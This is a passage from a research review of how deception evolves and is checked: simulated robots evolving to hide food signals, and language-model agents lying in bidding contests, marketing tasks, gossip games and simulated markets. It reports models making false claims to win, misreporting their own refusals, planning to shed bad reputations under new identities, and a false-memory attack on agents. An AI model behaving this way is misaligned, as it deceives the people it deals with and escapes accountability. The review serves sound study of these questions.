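so deceivers do better than investigators once permanent truth-tellers exceed 30 per cent of the population. By a similar calculation, truth-tellers do better than deceivers once permanent investigators exceed 20 per cent. In the simulations of fully connected populations, the two effects peaked at exactly these shares. On networks where a few agents had very many connections, 1 or 2 per cent was enough for a large effect.

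Song and colleagues also report that a penalty for exposed deceivers didn't stop the cycles. But at the values they used, an exposed deceiver loses 0.15 × (1 − ε), where ε is the size of the penalty, so a bigger penalty reduces the loss. The simulations therefore don't show that punishing exposed deceivers is ineffective.

Because truth-tellers in this game can't learn whom to avoid, they are useful to deceivers. Song and colleagues cite earlier work by Sarkadi and Lewis in which deception was evolutionarily stable when agents cared about doing better than others, but not when they cared only about their own payoffs.

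## Robots and language models selected to win with no check on lying

In the models above, researchers wrote the deceptive strategies in advance, and selection only determined how common each became. Selection can also produce misleading behaviour that nobody wrote. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied this with simulated robots that competed for food and could not recognise or punish one another.

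### Robots that gave away the location of food

Groups of ten robots searched a three-metre-square arena for food. The food and a source of poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. A robot gained a point for each moment it spent at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. Each robot could turn on a blue light that used no energy and was visible to the others. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food could lose its place.

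Each robot had 33 "genes", initially random numbers that determined how it responded to what it sensed. After each generation, the best-scoring fifth of the 1,000 robots supplied the genes for the next, with some mixing and mutation. Mitri and colleagues ran this for 500 generations and repeated the experiment 20 times.

At first, the robots lit up about half the time wherever they were. As they got better at finding food and staying there, more of the blue light came from around it, and robots began to drive towards blue light. To measure how well the light pointed to food, Mitri and colleagues ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from most to least blue. If the food is in each of these quarters for shares p₁ to p₄ of the time, the measure is

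I = 1 − H/ln 4, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

I is 0 if the light carries no information about where the food is, and 1 if it fully reveals the food's direction. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. I would be 0.12 if, for example, the food was in the bluest quarter 52 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent expected by chance, and equally often in each of the other three.

Then robots that lit up less near food had an advantage, because they attracted fewer competitors. The information in the light fell steeply between generations 16 and 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison.

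However, the light never stopped carrying some information about food. A robot gains by staying dark near food only if others would otherwise follow its light. As the light became a poorer guide to food, robots became less attracted to it, and selection for staying dark weakened until it only balanced the mutations that made robots light up again. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time.

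The direct evidence for this explanation is modest. The correlation between the robots' attraction to blue light and the strength of selection against lighting up near food averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through, robots lit up near food 8 per cent of the time instead of 12. But the light remained just as informative, because the robots also became better foragers and more of them gathered around the food.

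An earlier experiment with the same kind of robots produced something closer to lying than going dark, which conceals information without necessarily creating a false belief. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) found that unrelated robots selected for their individual scores tended to light up far from the food, though in 17 of 20 runs they were still attracted to blue light. Their colonies found less food than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled.

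Honest signals evolved when selection more strongly favoured robots that helped each other. This happened either when all ten robots in a colony had identical genes or when selection favoured whole colonies with high average scores rather than the best individuals. Under either condition, robots evolved to light up near the food in some runs and near the poison in others, and they did better than colonies without lights. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports a similar pattern in bacteria, whose signalling partly broke down when selection took place among less closely related cells.

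### The Bidding Arena

A language model, unlike a randomly wired robot, has already learned from human writing how people exaggerate in a sales pitch. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how such models change their strategies when they compete for contracts in a simulation called the Bidding Arena. They conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy".

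The arena has 50 scenarios, each with two bidders and a client. In one, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for no more than $5,000. A junior developer would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. A senior architect could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise everything the client wants. The client sees only what the bidders write, and the contest ends when the client chooses, so nobody finds out whether the winner could do the job.

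GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, acted as both the client and an auditor that compared the bidders' statements with their true abilities and counted the false claims. The bidders were six leading models from 2025. By default, their instructions told them to emphasise their strengths and didn't mention lying. After a session, one of the two bidders reflected on the result and rewrote its strategy, but only once. The table gives the results under the default instructions.

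| Model | Contests won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim, before and after | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

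On average, the win rate rose from 6 to 37 per cent, while the share of sessions with a false claim rose only from 88 to 94 per cent, so most of the deception was present before any model revised its strategy. When the instructions explicitly allowed lying, the average win rate rose from 7 to 41 per cent, and false claims appeared in about 95 per cent of sessions both before and after the revisions.

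The "before" figures are hard to interpret. They are identical to the results of a separate test in which each bidder made a single proposal, and most contests in that test had no winner. Qwen won 8 per cent of them as the first bidder and 4 per cent as the second, although the client was instructed to pick one of the two. A bidder that speaks only once should make false claims in the same share of sessions as of turns, but Qwen made them in 88 per cent of sessions and 52 per cent of turns. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from a change in format or scoring rather than from better lies.

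Such problems can be hard to spot from summary figures. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked the transcripts from another set of strategic games and found that a limit on answer length had made some models return empty answers. The software had silently replaced these with fixed moves, which invalidated one model's published profile.

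GPT-4o both chose the winner and judged which turns were deceptive, but a check against human judgement makes this less of a concern. In a sample of 50 sessions, two human experts agreed with its choice of winner 96 per cent of the time and mostly agreed with its judgements about deception. However, the experts chose from the same proposals and conversations, so their agreement doesn't show how well lying would work on a client who could ask for references or withhold payment.

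### Guiding the models towards honesty

Ying and colleagues also told some bidders to revise their strategies honestly and others to revise them deceptively. They tested three models on ten scenarios, three times each. They told the honest group, "Do not lie, as being caught will ruin your reputation", although bidders in the arena have no reputations. These runs also used the instructions that allowed lying, so the bidders had conflicting guidance.

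Gemini won every contest after honest guidance. Gemini and Kimi made false claims in only about 40 per cent of their turns, but they made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision. These bidders seem to have told more lies in fewer turns, since the number per session counts distinct deceptive claims. Ying and colleagues define it that way but interpret the increase as the extra rhetoric that honesty needs to win. Because the bidders still lied, their success shows little about how a truthful bidder would do.

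The evidence that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations has the same weakness. When bidders applied a strategy developed in one scenario to nine others, Gemini and Qwen both won all nine after deceptive guidance. After honest guidance, Qwen won 67 per cent, equivalent to six of the nine. This is a small difference in a small test, and Qwen's result after honest guidance was still far better than the 11 to 22 per cent that bidders won without any revision.

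### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative can't spread once almost everyone has adopted it. Let E(X, Y) be the payoff from playing X against Y. Deception, D, is stable against honesty, H, if

E(D, D) > E(H, D),

or if these are equal and E(D, H) > E(H, H). Suppose that the client always chooses one of two equally able bidders. Two liars then each win half the time, so deception is stable if an honest bidder wins less than half of its contests against liars. Ying and colleagues could have tested this by having truthful bidders compete with lying ones, but they only let one bidder revise its strategy once. There was no population in which successful strategies could spread, and no honest newcomer that could have tried to invade. The models' weights didn't change either, so the results show in-context adaptation rather than selection.

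Deception may well still be stable in this arena. If the client can't detect lies and nobody punishes them later, a bidder gains by lying whenever it improves the chance of winning. The junior developer who admits to needing 21 days will probably lose to anyone who promises 14. The experiment shows that models readily lie under these conditions, but it can't show whether they would lie if clients could check their claims or remember who had broken a promise.

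Lying doesn't always help language models win. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid exposure while the other players discuss whom to vote out. The models mostly gave evasive answers rather than outright lies. They became more evasive under social pressure, but this rarely improved their chances of winning.

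### Training on audience approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did change models' weights. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to write more like the winning versions. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

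Training selects the pitches an audience prefers, so if a model accidentally invents an attractive feature and the audience prefers that pitch, the model becomes more likely to invent similar features. After text-feedback training, for example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone.

The table shows how often models trained with text feedback beat their untrained versions, and how often their messages contained misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks).

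| Task and model | Contests won against untrained version | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False messages became more common in five of the six cases. The biggest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. The exception was Llama's posts, which became both more popular and more accurate, so training on approval doesn't always make false messages more common.

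El and Zou's headline figures overstate the link between winning and lying. They report that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from the simpler training method and the second from text feedback. With the simpler method, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 per cent. The election figures also combine results from different models.

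Lies can't explain most of the improvement in sales either. Llama's rate of false pitches rose by about 0.3 percentage points, or three more per thousand. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points by which Llama's win rate exceeded 50 per cent. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent under the simpler method, yet it won only 50.1 per cent of its sales contests. Some of the dishonesty therefore seems to be a side effect of learning a more persuasive style rather than a cause of higher sales.

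Training made Llama's product descriptions more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers. Human participants preferred the trained model's descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent.

The simulated customers and the client in the Bidding Arena never learned from a bad purchase, but the robots evolved to pay less attention to blue light as it became less informative. An audience that adapted this way might stop rewarding inflated claims, though it might also stop believing true ones.

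### When agents with the same goal mislead each other

Models may make false statements even when they aren't competing. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, put four copies of GPT-5.4 in a simulated world where a settlement used up food and water every round. The agents explored different regions and could report what they found or keep it to themselves. Their instructions didn't mention deception. In some games all four agents' goal was for the settlement to survive, in some each agent's goal was to end with the most resources, and in others the goals were mixed. There were 50 ten-round games of each type.

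The researchers compared each message with what its sender had seen. They also had a language model compare each agent's private plan with its messages, to judge whether any deception was deliberate.

| Agents' goals | Messages per agent per round | Messages classed as deceptive | Rounds with planned deception | Rounds with unplanned deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.86 | 29% | 5% | 20% |
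| Mixed | 0.74 | 19% | 10% | 12% |
| Competing | 0.41 | 22% | 25% | 6% |

Agents with a shared goal had the highest rate of deceptive messages. But the experiment counted a true report as fabrication if the sender had heard it from another agent and never visited the place, so helpful agents that passed on news could have been counted as deceptive. Shi (2026) explains this rule in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis that describes the experiment in more detail.

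Many of the other false reports were probably guesses. Fabrication became more common in later rounds, and the agents' private plans usually showed no intention to mislead. An agent also gains nothing by misinforming partners with the same goal, so most of these messages don't meet the definition of deception used here, even if they do harm.

Counting false messages misses much of what the competing agents did. They planned to mislead in a quarter of their rounds, but in 93 per cent of those rounds they sent no deceptive message. They mostly kept quiet about what they had found, much like the robots that stopped lighting up near food. *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011) likewise found that how often robots signalled was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were.

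Whether agents can stay silent probably affects whether they lie. In another of Shi's experiments, agents had to announce a move before making one, and in some of those games more than 90 per cent of the broken promises were planned. In a test that requires agents to speak, they may therefore plan lies when they would otherwise plan to stay silent.

In all three types of game, private messages were more often deceptive than public ones. Among competing agents, 44 per cent of 87 private messages were deceptive, compared with 16 per cent of public ones. The game had no system for tracking reputations, so the models may have learned from human writing that lying in front of an audience is riskier.

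## Reputation, gossip and sanctions among language-model agents

Bidders in the Bidding Arena could lie to clients who would never hear of them again. Other researchers have given language-model agents records of one another's conduct and ways to gossip about it, and have penalized cheating. Most of these experiments measure whether agents help one another, and only a few check whether they tell the truth. The models' weights stayed fixed in the experiments below, so an agent that behaved better was adapting to its prompt and memory.

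### Gossip between strangers

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether public gossip can make self-interested agents help strangers. Their system is called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network). In the main experiment, nine agents play the donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 unit so that the recipient gains 5. Each of the 36 possible pairs meets once, so no agent can return a favour or retaliate. Every agent is the donor four times and the recipient four times.

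The donor is the actor, the recipient is the witness, and the other seven agents are the audience. The audience can't see what the donor does. Afterwards the witness, who is free to lie, writes a public message about the donor's action in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent can read all earlier messages before deciding whether to help.

The prompt describes each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. It also warns donors that the message is permanent and may affect how others treat them, so the agents don't have to discover that gossip matters. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a harder test, in which merchants know their sales depend on a star rating but have to work out for themselves that false claims lower it.

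### When helping pays

Let γ be the discount factor, the value an agent puts on a payoff in its next round compared with the same payoff now. Suppose that everybody helps agents with a clean record and that witnesses tell the truth. An agent that always helps alternates between paying c and receiving b, so its total payoff is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses saves c but gets no help afterwards, so its total is zero. Helping is therefore at least as good when

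γ ≥ c/b.

This condition has the same form as those for tit-for-tat and for reputation among people. With b = 5 and c = 1, γ must be at least 0.2. Helping gains about 198 if γ is 0.99 and 2 if γ is 0.5, but it loses 0.5 if γ is 0.1.

The condition gives donors a reason to help, but witnesses have no incentive to be honest because they never meet the donor again and earn the same whatever they write. Truthful gossip can therefore persist in the model only because witnesses gain nothing by lying. A witness with a friend to protect would have a reason to lie.

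The strategy in Zhu and colleagues' proof also creates the problem Anna faced under image scoring, because a donor that refuses to help a known defector loses its own clean record. The threat of refusal therefore isn't credible unless the rule excuses such refusals, as simple standing does.

Even when γ is high enough, universal defection remains an equilibrium. If all the other agents refuse to help regardless of the messages, an agent that helps loses 1 each time and gets nothing back, so its best response is to refuse too. Refusing is also the best response if gossip is so unreliable that everyone ignores it. In theory, then, gossip can support cooperation, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular group of agents will cooperate.

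Cooperation should fail completely if the agents know when the game will end. A good reputation is worthless in the last round, so a self-interested donor refuses to give. The agents can foresee this, so a good reputation is also worthless in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Cooperation by model

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models released in 2024 and 2025, which are well behind today's best. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. In the endless games, γ was 0.99.

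| Model | Endless game, no gossip | Endless game, gossip | Known length, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model in the endless game, although the results for Qwen and Gemini varied a lot between runs. The "endless" games stopped without warning after 36 meetings, and the agents played the same number of rounds either way. The large drop in the last column therefore came from what the prompt said about the game.

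DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, followed the theory most closely. When γ was 0.1, too low to make helping worthwhile, they almost never helped. When it was 0.5, DeepSeek helped 80 per cent of the time and o4-mini 97 per cent. GPT-4o mini helped every time at both values, so its cooperation seems more a habit than a response to reputation.

The benefit also depended on the game. When both partners chose at the same time whether to help, DeepSeek in thinking mode again cooperated every time with gossip, but LLaMA did so only 17 per cent of the time. In a simulated market, DeepSeek in thinking mode made high-quality goods 99 per cent of the time with customer reviews and 11 per cent of the time without them. The sellers made no claims about quality, so all these results measure cooperation rather than honesty.

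### Defectors, colluders and false reports

Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always defected and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as reports of its behaviour accumulated. This was a fairly easy test, because the defector didn't try to hide anything.

In a harder test, two colluding agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. They could check the gossip against their own experience and other agents' reports. The earnings don't show how often they believed the lies, and a larger group of colluders could make more false reports that seemed to confirm one another.

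Some ordinary witnesses also made false statements. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen agent harshly condemned one that had helped. Neither agent gained anything obvious, so the statements may have been mistakes rather than deception.

Only one version measured honesty directly, by letting donors report on themselves. A donor could refuse to help and then claim that it had helped, although the recipient would also publish a report. The last column estimates how often donors lied about refusing. It assumes that donors who helped always said so, which means every false self-report came from a donor who had refused.

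| Model | Donors helped | Donors reported truthfully | Refusals misreported (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 100% | 100% | No refusals |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% | About half |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 91% | Nearly all |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 73% | 88% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% | 34% |
| Kimi K2 | 22% | 49% | 65% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% | Nearly all |
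| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 36% | 64% |

Much of the honesty in the third column therefore came from donors that had no refusal to hide. DeepSeek in chat mode told the truth 88 per cent of the time, but it seems to have lied about almost half of its refusals.

Self-reports also weakened cooperation in some groups. LLaMA agents helped 94 per cent of the time when only recipients could report, but 15 per cent when agents could also report on themselves. Kimi fell from 73 to 22 per cent and Qwen from 69 to zero. One Qwen agent reasoned that if its report contradicted the recipient's, others might not know which to believe. Zhu and colleagues point out that most models still cooperated more than they did with no gossip, but letting agents deny accusations made the accusations less effective for these three.

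The groups that lied most earned least. But selection depends on whether a single liar would do badly in a truthful group, and a comparison between groups doesn't show that. The test with colluders comes closer because liars and ordinary agents competed in the same group.

### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

Reputation helped cooperation much less in *CoopEval*, a comparison by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Six models played four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

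They then changed the rules in several ways to encourage cooperation. With repetition, the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round. With reputation, partners changed every round, but players could see a new partner's recent moves. In one version, they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

With mediation, players could let a third party choose for them under rules they all knew in advance. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both used it, but defect for anyone who used it alone. With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each did. For example, a player who defected against a cooperator might have to pay the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector would earn 2 instead of 0, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player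 did.

In the table, zero means players earned what they would if everybody defected, and 100 per cent means they earned what they would if everybody cooperated.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
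| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. The simulation selected among six finished models, none of which could learn a new way to cheat. The method didn't work for reputation because players changed partners throughout the game, so the experiment doesn't show whether selection would help there.

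Reputation did badly partly because of how the models used the records. They usually defected against a partner who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. An agent has little reason to build a good reputation if others treat it worse than a newcomer.

Several differences could explain why reputation worked better in ALIGN. The ALIGN agents valued the future more, and they read comments that praised or condemned behaviour instead of a list of moves. Each group also seems to have consisted of copies of one model, and those copies may interpret gossip in the same way. Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models and gave them accurate records, so they measured cooperation among agents that had no chance to lie about the past.

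### Starting with altruists

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) report much higher cooperation with their system, RepuNet, in which 20 agents rate one another, gossip and decide whom to meet again. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini agents cooperated in three settings.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving scheme | Investment |
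|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made much more difference than gossip, probably because agents could rate partners from their own experience and avoid the bad ones. Gossip was also of limited use as a warning, since about 90 per cent of it in the energy-saving scheme was positive.

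The investment game comes closest to measuring honesty. One agent proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment, another provides the money, and the proposer can then keep more than it promised. Reputation made proposers much more likely to keep their promises. But the experiment doesn't distinguish between a proposer that lied from the start and one that changed its mind.

In the prisoner's dilemma, prompts described ten of the 20 agents as altruistic and cooperative and the other ten as self-interested. Zhu and colleagues criticise this arrangement because the altruists give reputation a head start. The altruists supply good partners for others to find and make it likely that cooperation will be returned. Without reputation or gossip, cooperation fell to 9 per cent, so the altruists couldn't sustain it by themselves. But it remains unclear whether RepuNet could have started cooperation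 among 20 self-interested agents, where universal defection would also have been stable.

### Does repetition keep promises honest?

Repeated play increases cooperation and may also discourage broken promises, but the first effect doesn't prove the second. Suppose two agents announce their moves before each round of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent playing tit-for-tat responds to a defection in the same way whether its partner had promised to cooperate or said it would defect, so lying adds nothing to the penalty.

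A promise-breaker can still lose a great deal if its partner stops trusting it. Defecting after promising to cooperate gains 1 in that round, because the liar gets 3 instead of 2. If the two then defect for the rest of the game, the liar loses 1 per round. When the chance of another round is always δ, they can expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds, so keeping the promise is better if

δ/(1 − δ) > 1, that is, if δ > 0.5.

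At the 0.8 used in CoopEval, the liar gains 1 now and can expect to lose 4 later. But this deters lying only if both agents expect the relationship to continue and the victim responds this harshly. An agent that forgives quickly, or one that knows which round is the last, gives its partner more reason to lie. CoopEval's players made no announcements, so its results can't show whether repetition alone would make announcements reliable.

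### A market in which sellers can lie

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues measured lying directly in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026). In their TruthMarketTwin simulation, GPT-4o plays ten sellers and ten buyers who trade for ten rounds. Each seller decides what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. Prices depend on the advertised quality, and buyers find out the true quality only after paying.

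| True quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |

In one version of the market, buyers could only give sellers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the other, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, called a warrant. A cheated buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the $8. The seller then lost $2 on the sale instead of making $6.

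In the earlier notation, an undetected lie earns G = 6, honesty earns H = 4, and a detected lie costs S = 2. Lying about a product with a warrant therefore pays only if the chance of a challenge is below (6 − 4)/(6 + 2), or one in four. Cheated buyers gain $7 by challenging, so they have a good reason to.

Fraudulent sales fell from 13 per cent with ratings alone (an average of 46 out of 357 per run) to 3 per cent when warrants were added (14 out of 462), and both buyers and sellers earned more. A warrant is an example of a signal that unequal costs keep honest, since truthful sellers get their deposit back and liars lose it.

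The experiment is a poor test of reputation, though. Buyers bought everything on offer, so bad ratings never lost a seller any money, as Lei and colleagues acknowledge. A seller interested only in profit should have lied about every product in the market that had only ratings. The sellers were instructed to maximise profit and told they could advertise any quality, yet they were mostly honest.

The effect of warrants is puzzling for the same reason. Products without warrants sold just as well, so a profit-maximising seller would have left the warrants off and kept lying. The sellers may have responded more to the idea of enforcement than to the payoffs. If so, a model trained on profits from this market might learn to lie more.

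Lei and colleagues also asked sellers about their plans. In the market with ratings alone, every seller intended to exploit the final rounds, when ratings would no longer matter, and 63 per cent on average intended to discard a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. The much lower rate of fraud suggests that sellers often didn't act on these intentions.

With ratings alone, fraudulent sales unexpectedly fell from 46 to an average of 7 to 10 per run when sellers heard about rising fees, a price war or their own debts. The sellers could also message one another in these runs, which may explain the fall. Adding warrants cut fraud to one sale or fewer under fees and debt, but only to 8 during a price war.

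### Who will pay to enforce the rules?

A warrant relies on a buyer to make a challenge, but the buyer gets back more than it pays. Sanctions are harder to sustain when one agent bears the burden and the whole group benefits.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language-model agents play a repeated public goods game. The agents could choose to join an institution whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Some conventional language models reached and sustained high cooperation, while reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated much less. The study measured contributions and sanctions, so it provides no evidence about lying.

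Zhu and colleagues dispute that reasoning itself makes models uncooperative. The reasoning models they tested defected when cooperation didn't benefit them, but o4-mini went from never helping to helping 98 per cent of the time once it could earn a reputation. Tewolde and colleagues found that models without lengthy reasoning also defected when nothing encouraged cooperation. A model that is good at calculating its own payoffs may contribute less when sanctions are weak and more when they are reliable. It may also leave punishment to others.

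Gossip avoids some of this problem because agents give up nothing to do it. But models do not always criticise defectors. In ALIGN's two-way game, reasoning models used a negative tone only 43 per cent of the time after seeing a defection, and chat models 38 per cent.

Agents that work together can also leave the checking to others. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams checked for problems less than an agent working alone, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Having the agents criticise one another's work didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. A named lead makes it clear whose job it is to check. The finding is about safe conduct rather than honesty, and a safety lead would need a way to recognise a lie before it could report one.

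### What does a reputation belong to?

Reputation works only if a bad record follows whoever earned it. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that language-model agents don't meet this condition. An agent combines a model, a prompt, a memory, tools and the software that connects them. Its operator can replace any of these parts and keep the agent's name.

Suppose a firm's sales agent earns excellent ratings with a careful model and a prompt that encourages honesty. The firm then switches to a cheaper model and a prompt that encourages exaggeration. Customers still see the old ratings, though these are now a poor guide to how the agent will behave. If the ratings fall, the firm can delete the agent and start again under another name. Someone else might also copy a trusted agent, change it, and benefit from the copy's resemblance to the original.

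A seller can also limit the harm from bad reviews by using several identities. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a market in which a single deceptive seller controls several, each with its own reputation, so a bad review damages only one. The identities all sell poor goods as better ones and write in different styles, so buyers can't easily tell that they are connected.

Hu and colleagues also doubt that agents learn from punishment, because the lesson exists only in a prompt or stored memory, which someone can erase or falsify. They cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with a 98 per cent success rate.

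An agent can also build a reputation much faster than a person. It might complete thousands of small jobs honestly in a few hours and then cheat on one large job. This is a problem for any system that counts honest jobs without considering how much was at stake in each.

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents, and that we should monitor and restrict them instead. That goes too far, because an agent doesn't need to suffer from a bad reputation to respond to it, as o4-mini did in ALIGN. But their objection limits what we can learn about open markets from ALIGN and RepuNet, because agents in those experiments couldn't change their names and nobody replaced their models or prompts halfway through.

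### Identifiers, deposits and liable owners

One response is to give every agent a permanent identifier, like the registration number on an aircraft. If an authority limited how many identifiers each operator could have, operators would find it harder to escape a bad record by starting again. Hu and colleagues object that the identifier would track only the agent's name, not the system using it. An operator can change an agent's prompt without anyone noticing, whereas inspectors can examine an aircraft for changes.

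They therefore favour tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration. Any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new assessment and reset the agent's reputation. It is hard to decide which changes should count. An agent's memory may change with every job, so a strict rule would leave it with no reputation. A looser rule would let operators make important changes without a reset.

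Another reply is to require a deposit for each new identity, which the operator loses if the agent cheats. The deposit has to exceed the gain from cheating. In Lei and colleagues' market, a seller can earn $54 per round by passing off nine low-quality products as high-quality ones, or $16 by honestly selling four high-quality ones, a difference of $38. If buyers need two rounds to notice, a liar with a new identity earns an extra 2 × $38 = $76, so the deposit would have to be more than $76. A deposit that large would also keep out honest newcomers who couldn't afford it.

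Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation, and say it leaves the other problems unsolved. But deposits would help with at least one of these, because an operator who secretly replaces an honest model with a dishonest one still loses the deposit when the new model is caught. Warrants depend even less on a stable identity, because the seller stakes money on a single claim and buyers need to know nothing about the seller's past. Warrants work only for claims that somebody can check before the seller gets the money back.

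The last reply is to hold an agent's owner responsible. A company can replace all its staff and products and still care about its reputation, because its owners and managers lose money if customers leave. Hu and colleagues agree that this can work for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators. They expect it to become harder as agents hire other agents, since the person at the end of the chain may barely understand or control what happened. Some agents may have no owner. They discuss a proposal for a new kind of corporation, run by AI but owned by people, that could hold property and be sued.

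An owner who is penalized whenever an agent's lie is discovered also has a reason to replace that agent, though perhaps with one whose lies are harder to detect.

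## Reputation in reinforcement learning: what agents learn when their policies are updated

The language-model agents in ALIGN kept the same weights throughout. Reinforcement learning changes an agent's policy, which turns its observations into actions, so experiments that use it resemble selection more closely. The agents in these experiments are usually small neural networks that start with random weights. They have not been trained on text about gossip or reputation, so any use of reputation must come from their rewards or from what the researchers build in.

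### Why reputation is hard to learn

An agent has to learn both to judge others by their records and to maintain a good record itself, and neither is useful until agents have learned the other. Suppose untrained agents play the donation game and help at random. Nobody's help depends on anyone's record, so a donor loses c and gains nothing later. Training therefore makes helping rarer. Once everyone refuses to help, all the records look alike, and no agent can earn more by reading them or by improving its own.

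In 2021, Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues found that cooperation didn't emerge from scratch in their basic experiment, as Lin, Poupart and colleagues recount in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026). Anastassacos's team got it started either by adding agents with fixed strategies or by giving agents a bonus reward for strategies that would do well against a copy of themselves.

Learning to help is difficult even where reputation matters, because the reward for helping arrives late and indirectly. The recipient has to report the help, and a third agent has to read the report and act on it. By then the donor has done many other things that could explain its reward.

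### Earlier work on learned sanctions

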